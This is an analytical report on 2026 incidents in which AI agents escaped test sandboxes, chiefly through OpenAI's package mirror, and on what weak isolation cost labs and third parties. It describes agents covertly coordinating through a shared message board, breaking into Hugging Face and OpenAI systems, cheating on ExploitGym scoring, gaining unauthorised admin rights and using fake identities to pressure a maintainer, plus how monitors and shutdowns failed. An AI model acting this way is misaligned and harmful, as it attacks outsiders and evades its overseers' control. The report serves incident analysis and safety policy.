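The most damaging path to the internet left open in 2026 was a package mirror at OpenAI. The sandboxes could not connect to the internet directly, but the mirror could, and agents learned to send requests through it. OpenAI left the mirror connected so that agents could install software, and there is no sign that it did so to save money. It underestimated what agents could do with the mirror, and its staff then missed or misjudged warnings for eight weeks. Mistakes of judgement also explain most of the other paths left open that year, although a shortage of engineers' time may have contributed to some of them.

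### A mirror with its own connection

OpenAI hosted the mirror itself, using Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. It chose a mirror because this reduced the sandboxes' direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable, so the mirror was partly a security measure.

OpenAI gave many workloads the same login for the mirror. One login is easier to manage than thousands, but sharing it let agents read what agents in other sandboxes had written. It presumably also made it harder to tell which sandbox had sent a request, and OpenAI lists poor attribution among the risks its network controls were meant to reduce.

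### Warnings in spring

Agents first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach them through the mirror and failed, but it left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. The shared login let them do this without hacking anything. The notes became a message board where agents in separate sandboxes exchanged requests and, later, techniques and passwords.

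On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the mirror, partly by using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload found another indirect path by misusing the permitted service that supplied web pages. They found access tokens, which work like passwords, that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to publish material on the company's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the break-in Hugging Face later disclosed.

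Around this time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that there had been unauthorized internet access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company "knew in late May" that models were reaching the open internet. That is true of the team, but apparently not of the people who could have ordered a company-wide response. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July and had not understood why communication between agents mattered.

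Nobody closed the route, and the agents kept improving it. By 4 June they could direct the mirror to outside addresses they chose. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator rights over the mirror.

OpenAI was also still training models during these weeks, so leaving the route open let its agents practise using it. Its later review found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over the course of one training run, and that some earned rewards for doing so. That run contributed to the internal research model behind most of the July attack.

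### Two decisions to carry on

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The decision may have seemed reasonable at the time, because an alarm is less surprising during a hacking test, when agents are supposed to do things that look like hacking, although the mirror was not part of the test. OpenAI's technical report does not give the staff's reasons, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises it for containing essentially no employee reasoning. Those reasons matter to the cost argument because people at OpenAI knew about the route by 27 June and left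 it open.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the mirror so heavily that it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted which requests agents could send to the mirror. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

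The repair worked against the old method, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt mirror, which had been online for less than two days. Agents had found another flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

OpenAI's most serious mistake was probably fixing only the flaws it knew of. Sandboxes could still reach the mirror, and the mirror could still reach the internet, so any new flaw in a large piece of software could reopen the route. During the rebuild, OpenAI could have disconnected the mirror from the internet and let agents install only the packages the mirror already held.

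### From Hugging Face to disclosure

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they developed a way to cheat at any ExploitGym task, then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept it.

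On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI had already paid for outbound controls, and they blocked this direct route, so the agent went through the mirror instead.

Agents then guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July they broke in, using flaws in Hugging Face's systems and credentials that people had exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored material in an account at another company and relayed requests through a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

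Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found the connection because its agents attacked OpenAI too. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A security alert that day led responders to the ExploitGym evaluation, and they began stopping it about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. OpenAI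 disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

### Closing the route took about a day

OpenAI made most of the network changes on 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running, greatly reduced the sandboxes' outbound traffic and their use of the web-page service, and deleted private network links to that service. It required every sandbox to run in a microVM and at first denied all of them outbound access. It blocked their access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from the sandbox environment. By 23 July it had shut down all known work with the research model's family, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

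These changes came 55 days after agents first got out through the mirror and 23 days after the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI was evidently technically able to block outbound access within about a day. The delay to research afterwards was a larger burden than the work of blocking access.

In May, OpenAI could have given its hacking evaluations a separate mirror with no outside connection, a narrower measure that would have interrupted much less work. At the storage price and size assumed earlier for packages, a second copy would cost about $30,000 a year. If an engineer who costs $1 million a year needed a month to set it up, that would add about $83,000. The month is a guess, but even ten times as much work would cost less than $1 million. The savings from sharing one mirror are far too small to explain why OpenAI did it.

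### The September misconfiguration

OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes by September, but on 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filters, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The model reached a public chatbot while trying to identify a person from a few clues, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

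OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. Detection was much faster than in the spring, when agents had used the mirror for weeks. An automatic system should then have ended the training run, but it failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training.

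This opening was more likely caused by a mistake in a filter than by unwillingness to pay. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient, but OpenAI had by then spent heavily on them and had good reason to avoid a second embarrassment.

Haste may have contributed, since engineers who change many network rules quickly are more likely to leave a gap. OpenAI had warned in August that security gaps often come from human error or from several changes that seem unrelated. The failed shutdown is harder to excuse, because regular drills might well have revealed the fault, and a drill on a small test run would have used very little computing power.

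### The UK institute gave its agents the internet

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they were able to cause trouble without escaping. From 25 to 28 July, it was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that the institute wanted to test them under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents ran in virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

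In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, though it admits that several attempts came close to succeeding.

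The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. SC Media dates the first public disclosure to 4 August.

AISI's explanation is that its staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

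Cost was probably not the reason, since AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Extending them to the cyber ranges would have taken some engineering, but AISI had the tools and people who knew how to use them. It now requires teams to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's models also got into live systems during external tests of their hacking skills, because the misunderstanding with Irregular that Axios reported had left the models online. When two organisations share a test, each can assume that the other has closed the network. Anthropic paused these tests and resumed them about a month later with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

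Tech Times UK's *Claude Tried to Hack Its Way Out of Anthropic's Sandbox* (2026) reports a separate case, in which Anthropic halted high-risk training after Claude gained unauthorised access to a system during training. By contrast, in the internal evaluations Anthropic described in October, Claude had live web access and misused it. Anthropic, like AISI, had allowed the connection but not what the agent did with it.

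Google and Meta have featured less in the public discussion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report. This suggests that agents at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic also try to get round restrictions. But the incidents include many kinds of misbehaviour, and their number doesn't show whether a particular company left a connection open or why.

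### What caused each opening

The table gives the most likely cause of each opening, or of the decision to keep it open. The last column covers whether more money would have made a difference.

| Opening or decision | Likeliest cause | Evidence | Would a bigger budget have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mirror had outside access | Convenience for researchers, and an outdated view of what models could do | Some tasks needed packages; OpenAI set its controls for the threat as it then understood it | Probably not, since a separate offline mirror was cheap |
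| Many OpenAI workloads shared one login | Convenience | OpenAI removed the login from new workloads within about a day of finding the compromise | No |
| Agents could publish through OpenAI's web-page service | Outdated view, or misconfiguration | OpenAI provided the service for access to web content, and agents used it to write to outside sites | Probably not |
| OpenAI let the evaluation continue on 27 June | Unclear responsibility, and an outdated view | On-call staff knew about the message board, while leaders did not | No, but stopping would have cost some research time |
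| OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July | Outdated view, perhaps with pressure to resume | Staff repaired known flaws and kept the mirror's outside access | Possibly, if engineers were short of time |
| OpenAI's filters had a gap in September | Misconfiguration | The environment was supposed to restrict access, and the filters missed one route | Possibly, through more testing |
| AISI allowed open internet access | Outdated view, and a wish for realism | AISI had not reviewed a decision it made for weaker models | No, since it used tighter controls elsewhere |
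| Anthropic's models had internet access in outside tests | Unclear responsibility | Anthropic and its evaluator misunderstood each other | Probably not |

"Money saved" is not the most likely cause in any row. This is weaker evidence against a cost motive than it looks, because most of the explanations come from the organisations that made the mistakes. A company would rather admit to misreading a new threat than to refusing to pay for security. The independent investigation at OpenAI can't settle whether saving money was the cause either. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company, but METR's full report of the same name (2026) concentrates on how the agents behaved and reasoned.

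The evidence for "unclear responsibility" is stronger. OpenAI is setting out which teams must take part when a model misbehaves, and who can decide to pause work or isolate a system. It also wants to ensure that employees' concerns about such behaviour reach the right people. OpenAI would have little reason to plan these changes if responsibilities had been clear in May and June.

### What could they have foreseen?

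OpenAI says its earlier controls "balanced security and utility" given its understanding of the threat at the time. This is a reasonable defence of the original design, because tasks needed packages, a mirror is a normal way to supply them, and the agents exploited flaws that the mirror's developer did not know about. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would share discoveries through a package service.

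At least part of this surprised outside specialists too. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, from iximiuz Labs, a site about Linux and containers, calls it "not much of a surprise" that an attacker can combine several flaws. The writer was far more surprised by how good agents had already become at finding such combinations.

But OpenAI did not have to predict any particular flaw. Security engineers already design against indirect paths with ordinary human attackers in mind.

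There were also public warnings about agents in particular. On 23 March, AISI published a test of whether agents can break out of their containers. On 20 April, it described an experiment in which an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures, and inferred the identity of an operator. By then it was clear that developers should expect agents to explore their surroundings. These warnings also make AISI's own lapse in July harder to excuse. The test that went wrong began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, and on the day of that disclosure AISI had reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

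OpenAI's defence gets weaker as the year goes on. In April, the company had only general warnings. By late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet. By 5 July, its responders knew that an intruder controlled the mirror, and they had already linked earlier suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test. This should have changed OpenAI's understanding of the threat, but it resumed the tests two days later with the mirror still connected. The company now concedes that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response.

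One reason for the slow change may be that OpenAI treated the problem as an ordinary break-in. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Fixing the flaw is enough if the only problem is a flaw in a product, but hundreds of agents motivated to find a way out will look for the next one, so engineers have to remove the connection.

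### Is staff time a cost?

Some of the evidence fits a shortage of engineers' time. The agents that attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July exploited a recently published kernel flaw on a machine that the company had not yet patched. Companies often fall behind on such fixes when maintenance staff have too much to do, although this flaw may simply have been too new to have been patched in time.

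AISI's repairs also took a lot of work. On 1 October 2026, about nine weeks after the incident, AISI reported in its update *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that several teams, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, had completed a first phase. An organisation that foresaw in the spring how much work this would take might well have put it off.

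But the measures that would have helped most at OpenAI needed much less time. The team that saw disallowed internet access in late May needed to tell someone who could act on it, and on 27 June staff needed to stop one evaluation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, so repeating ten attempts at each, at $100 an attempt, would have cost about $900,000, roughly the yearly cost of one engineer. Both the number of attempts and the price are guesses, and a lab would usually keep the results it already had, which would reduce the cost.

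Limited monitoring is more likely to have saved real money. OpenAI had long monitored its agents' reasoning, but mainly when employees used them for coding, and much less in research workloads. It believes its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That system is expensive to run, so monitoring research workloads less probably saved a lot of money. OpenAI does not give cost as the reason, and it may have thought research agents posed little danger.

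Staff time counts as a cost if engineers would have done the work had they had time. If an engineer had asked in May for an offline mirror, and a manager had refused because the next model needed the whole team, OpenAI would have been saving time at other people's risk, and the cost argument would be largely right. If nobody asked, a bigger team would not have helped. It seems more likely that nobody asked that spring, because the leaders in charge of incidents did not know there was anything to fix.

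The early July case is less clear. The responders knew that the mirror was compromised, and they rebuilt it within hours. The evaluations stopped for only two days, which suggests that people wanted them back quickly. With less hurry, OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests off until it had disconnected the mirror.

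## What did weak isolation cost afterwards, and who paid?

OpenAI probably lost between $30 million and $200 million of computing time to the two training pauses that followed its agents' escapes, before counting engineers' time or delayed models. Hugging Face and at least half a dozen other organisations had to deal with break-ins by AI agents that were supposed to be in a test. A lab's own losses are large enough to justify the cheaper kinds of isolation, but some more expensive kinds are worth buying only if the lab also has to count other people's losses.

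### The work that stopped

OpenAI stopped research several times in 2026, and each stop covered different work.

| What stopped | For how long | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research workloads that could run code or use online tools | From July, with a significant number still waiting on 18 August | Frontier models in research clusters |
| OpenAI's first training pause | 14 days | RL on its latest models intended for release |
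| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | That run |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by its newest models |
| AISI's riskiest cyber evaluations | About nine weeks | Tests of how well models can attack computer systems |

Any workload that stopped in July and had not resumed by 18 August had lost at least four weeks. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the stricter environments first, so research on making models more capable was probably delayed longest.

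OpenAI also abandoned some work. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack, a model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the September escape, OpenAI said it would not restart the training run involved and would begin a new one with more alignment training. It has not disclosed how much computing went into the quarantined model or the abandoned run. Ten days of training on 10,000 GPUs would cost about $48 million at Amazon's list price, although a lab keeps the code and the lessons from a run it abandons.

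AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and was able to resume most of its work around 1 October. If 20 people, each costing $200,000 a year, spent those nine weeks on repairs, the work cost about $700,000. The headcount and the cost per person are both guesses. The public may have lost more than the institute did, because OpenAI released Astra, the model it feared might have critical hacking abilities, while these evaluations were suspended. AISI may have tested Astra in other ways, but it could not have run its highest-risk evaluations as usual.

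### What 25 days of delay cost

Any workload stopped by both the 14-day and the 11-day pause lost 25 days, or 6.8 percent of a year. The cost depends on how much of OpenAI's computing those workloads used and on whether the machines sat idle.

OpenAI has published neither figure. Its computing for research and development was projected to cost about $9 billion in 2025, so stopping all of it for 25 days would have wasted $616 million. That figure is far too high, because other research and product work continued during the August pause (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of models it released. A third is a reasonable guess for the share of computing the pause affected.

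| Share of research computing affected | Every affected machine idle | Half of them idle |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $62 million | $31 million |
| One third | $205 million | $103 million |
| All of it | $616 million | $308 million |

OpenAI's budget was probably larger in 2026 than in 2025, and all of these figures would rise with it.

OpenAI had plenty of other uses for the machines. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. GPUs freed from training could have served customers if OpenAI was able to switch them over quickly, but switching a large cluster takes some work, which may not be worthwhile for a pause that could end any day. The middle figure of about $100 million assumes that OpenAI found other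 uses for half the machines.

Delaying a product can cost more than leaving computers idle. A model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so a two-week delay postpones about $384 million of revenue. Some customers will wait and pay later, while others will go to a rival. Axios reported on 7 August that the work on Astra's safeguards could delay its release, but customers had the model by 11 September, so any delay lasted only weeks. The hold on the largest training run could cost more, because it postpones whichever model that run was meant to produce.

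These pauses had other causes besides weak sandboxes. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its own rules required it to stop and add protections once it judged that Astra might be dangerous. It would have had to do some of this work even if no agent had escaped, but much less of it in August if its sandboxes had already met the new standard. If isolation accounts for only a tenth of the middle estimate, its share is still $10 million, about 90 times the estimated price of giving the hacking tests their own offline package mirror.

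### Why isolation costs more afterwards

OpenAI's engineers were rebuilding a sandbox system that researchers depended on every day, so their work could interrupt research in a way that building one from scratch would not. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* reports that, among other changes, they removed vulnerable shared services, took away permissions that workloads held all the time, and extended security logging. Each of these changes can break a workload that relied on the old setup, which is why OpenAI had to review workloads one by one. If the restrictions had been in place from the start, researchers would have written their tasks to fit them.

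OpenAI also had to redo part of the work, because its first round of upgrades left the gap that a model found in September. That month, a run continued for two and a half hours after an automatic stop failed. By November, OpenAI had added *Control Room*, a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds. Such a system is much easier to install with ten workloads than with thousands.

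Anthropic's repairs give an idea of how many people a retrofit can take. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. At $1 million a year each, 150 engineers cost $12.5 million a month, so 12 days of their work would cost as much as the $5 million estimated earlier for blocking outbound traffic. Many of them were presumably working on things other than sandboxes, so the monthly figure is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on isolation. Anthropic also went without their product work during that time.

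Software engineers have long believed that late repairs cost more. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) says that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as fixing it during early design, but puts the ratio closer to five for small, non-critical systems. The evidence for such ratios is weaker than their popularity suggests. Much of it comes from large projects of the 1970s, when a change could take weeks to reach users. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that problems did not consistently take more effort to fix later.

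Neither finding applies directly to sandboxes. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of fixing individual defects, and by that measure OpenAI's repairs were quick, since it rebuilt the mirror within days in July. Most of the later expense came from stopping research and redesigning the connections between many systems, which a ratio for ordinary bugs doesn't include.

Waiting also has some advantages. A lab that built elaborate isolation in 2023 would have spent money containing agents that could barely use a web browser, and might have guarded against the wrong things. The best time to build was probably after agents had started to find security flaws but before labs had thousands of workloads to move.

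Advice now favours doing this work first. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and to test their emergency shutdown. Both documents came out after the incidents, so they don't show what labs had been told in the spring.

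### What other people paid

Hugging Face had the largest clean-up. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to several of its server clusters and took production credentials from servers in four regions. They also got some private data and access to the company's internal messaging. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to find the intruders, shut them out, replace credentials and check what the agents had changed, all before it knew where the attack came from. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, recounts that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. Earlier Fortune coverage, linked in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-source model for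 help because the guardrails on American models hindered its defence.

There appears to be no public figure for what this cost. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States, including investigation, notification and lost business. Hugging Face is a US company and the attack was unusually complex, so $10 million is a reasonable working figure. It could be too high, because IBM's average includes companies that lost millions of customers' records, and OpenAI describes the private data its agents took as limited.

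The agents broke into Hugging Face to get proof that they had solved their test tasks in the approved way. OpenAI's scoring program never checked for that, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Other organisations were affected too:

- OpenAI's agents compromised four services in total, as Alspach reports, including an application that a customer ran on Modal.
- Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests. According to Beijing Business Today, two of the companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.
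- One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- A model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).
- OpenAI warned US government agencies that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on their websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission found no access to non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any impact.

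Most of these victims probably lost much less than Hugging Face. But even a harmless intrusion takes time, because someone has to confirm that it was harmless. The volunteer who maintains an open-source project and has to fend off an agent's fake identities also loses time, and probably won't seek compensation for it.

### When isolation pays

A lab that considers only its own interests should buy isolation if

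cost of isolation < fall in the probability of an incident × the lab's loss from an incident

For society as a whole, other people's losses belong in the calculation as well:

cost of isolation < fall in the probability of an incident × (the lab's loss + everyone else's loss)

Suppose an incident costs the lab $100 million, the middle estimate for OpenAI's pauses, and costs five outside companies $10 million each. Suppose also that a sealed site for the most dangerous tests costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 20 percent to 5 percent.

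The site would save the lab 15 percent of $100 million on average, or $15 million a year, which is less than the $20 million the lab would have to spend, so it rationally does without the site. Society would save 15 percent of $150 million, or $22.5 million, so the site is worth building. The lab leaves out the other $7.5 million a year of expected damage because other companies would pay for it.

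The probabilities are invented, and nobody has data on enough incidents to estimate them well. It is easier to use the rule to calculate how much isolation would have to reduce the yearly risk to be worth its price.

| Isolation | Estimated cost | Fall needed if the lab counts its own $100 million | Fall needed if it counts all $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offline mirror for hacking tests | $0.11 million | 0.1 points | 0.08 points |
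| Blocking outbound traffic on existing machines | $5 million | 5 points | 3.3 points |
| Sealed site with 96 GPUs for dangerous tests | $17 million | 17 points | 11 points |
| New cluster, microVMs and offline copies | $100 million | 100 points | 67 points |
| Sealed site with 10,000 GPUs | $176 million or more | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |

The offline mirror would have paid for itself even if it had prevented only one incident in a thousand years. To break even, blocking outbound traffic would have to cut the yearly chance of an incident by five percentage points, which seems plausible for a lab whose agents escaped at least twice in one year. Its cost is mostly a one-off, so the yearly cut needed is smaller if the work lasts several years. A strict air gap around all training would cost more than it saved, even if it prevented an incident of this size that was otherwise certain to happen.

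This suggests that losses to others were not the main reason sandboxes were weak in 2026. OpenAI probably lost several times as much as Hugging Face did, and avoiding its own losses would have justified the cheap measures that could have closed the worst route. A lab would reject those measures only if it badly underestimated the risk. For example, if OpenAI had believed that blocking outbound traffic would lower the chance of an incident by one percentage point, it would have valued the work at $1 million and turned it down at $5 million.

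Losses outside the lab matter much more for disasters worse than any that happened in 2026. If an escape could shut down hospitals or payment systems and do $50 billion of damage, reducing the yearly chance of it from one in a thousand to almost nothing would be worth about $50 million a year to society. The lab might value that reduction at far less, since it cannot lose more than it owns and may never have to compensate most of the victims. An air gap around training makes more sense as protection against this kind of event than against another Hugging Face incident.

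### Rivals

Competition can make a lab reject cheap isolation that would leave nearly everyone better off. Suppose that blocking outbound traffic costs $5 million and also delays the next model by a week, during which $20 million of profit goes to a rival. The lab now compares a cost of $25 million with an expected saving of $15 million, and leaves the sandboxes open. Most of the $20 million isn't a loss to society, because customers still get a model and the rival gets the money.

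OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave each a reason to look both fast and safe.

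Rivalry can also give labs a reason to isolate their agents. A lab that has to stop for 25 days after an escape falls 25 days behind, so the fastest lab has the most to lose from a serious incident. But this holds only if labs do stop. OpenAI paused voluntarily, under rules it had written, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again. A lab that carried on after an escape would avoid most of the $100 million loss, and so would lose most of its selfish reason to isolate. A law requiring a pause after every serious escape would restore that reason.

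If every lab followed the same rule, most of the $20 million in the example would disappear, because they would all lose the same week. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with rivals. OpenAI has since said it will work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". The government may not help much, since President Trump, asked about the risks that month, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

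### Liability and insurance

Making labs pay for the damage they cause is the most direct way to make them count other people's losses. In the sealed-site example, a lab that had to compensate all five companies would face a loss of $150 million. It would build the site, because doing so would save it $22.5 million a year on average.

American negligence law already contains a version of this rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Under that test, a lab would have trouble defending a decision not to spend $113,000 on an offline mirror. But US courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and most of the cost of cleaning up after a break-in falls into that category.

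The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Liability applies only after damage is done, but the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice an open route out of a sandbox before an agent does. Another proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That may be too late to prevent escapes like those in 2026, which happened during training and testing.

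Liability works badly if victims don't know what happened to them. Suppose the five companies detect and prove only half of their losses. The lab then expects to pay $25 million instead of $50 million, and its average saving falls to $18.75 million, so it again declines to spend $20 million. Courts could correct for this by doubling the damages. A duty to report escapes would also help, and it may be necessary because a lab that has to pay for every break-in it admits to has less reason to tell anyone. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic.

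Insurance could narrow the gap if insurers charge less for well-isolated sandboxes, but it could widen the gap if they cover break-ins without inspecting anything, because labs would then have less reason to isolate. Insurers have little history on which to base prices, and they have been wary of the largest labs. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. A $300 million policy would cover the $50 million in the example several times over, but less than one percent of a $50 billion disaster. Insurers may have more influence over smaller developers, because a single $10 million claim could ruin them and they might have to prove that their sandboxes are closed to get cover.

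## How much protection does isolation buy?

Cutting agents off from the internet protects outsiders and stops agents from fetching answers online. It does much less to protect the lab's own network, and very little to protect people from a model after its release. Complete isolation from the internet would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents could still have cheated on their tests and attacked the company's own servers.

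### What agents can still do offline

Most of the cheating OpenAI sees in training consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's saved history. A sealed sandbox blocks access to the websites. But when the company reviewed the training behind the July attack, it also found cheating that needed no outside connection. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its answer and earned a reward. Another had to set a particular time on a post on an imitation social media site, but the site had no way to do so. The agent gained administrator rights in its sandbox and changed the time. The imitation site ran locally, so taking training offline would not have prevented this.

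Agents can also damage the lab's own systems. On 19 July, agents took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure and used stolen credentials to set up equipment that might have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. An agent with enough control over the internal network can therefore undo its own isolation. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 sections of the mirror that agents had used for messages.

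Isolation would have made the attack on OpenAI somewhat harder, because the agents adapted a published exploit for an unpatched kernel flaw. Patching the flaw promptly might have helped just as much. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the flaw was weeks old (Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*), so OpenAI had some time to fix it.

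A shared service lets agents build on each other's work even when none of them can reach the internet. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the mirror before being shut down, and used them to regain administrator access. A lab can reduce this risk by giving each group of sandboxes its own read-only mirror and wiping it between runs. But it would have to test these restrictions, since OpenAI's agents found a second way to leave notes after the company had removed the first.

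Green worries that the same behaviour could spread among agents that people use every day. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green compares the notes in the mirror to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm consists of a message that changes what an agent does and an agent that passes the message on. Personal assistants that read email and shared documents could supply both. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread such messages, though he has not seen it happen outside experiments. Isolating training sandboxes would not stop such a worm, because a personal assistant has to be connected to be useful.

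Labs also give their own staff's agents a lot of access. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that its developers routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. With agents like these, protection has to come from limits on what they may do with their access. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its operator had restricted which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on.

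After release, customers run the model outside the lab's training sandboxes, and some may use it to attack other people. Any one lab can prevent only some of this misuse, because attackers can use competing models instead. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Isolation helps a little with misuse, because when agents cannot look up a test's answers, the results give the lab a better idea of which safeguards a model needs.

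### Can barriers keep up with better agents?

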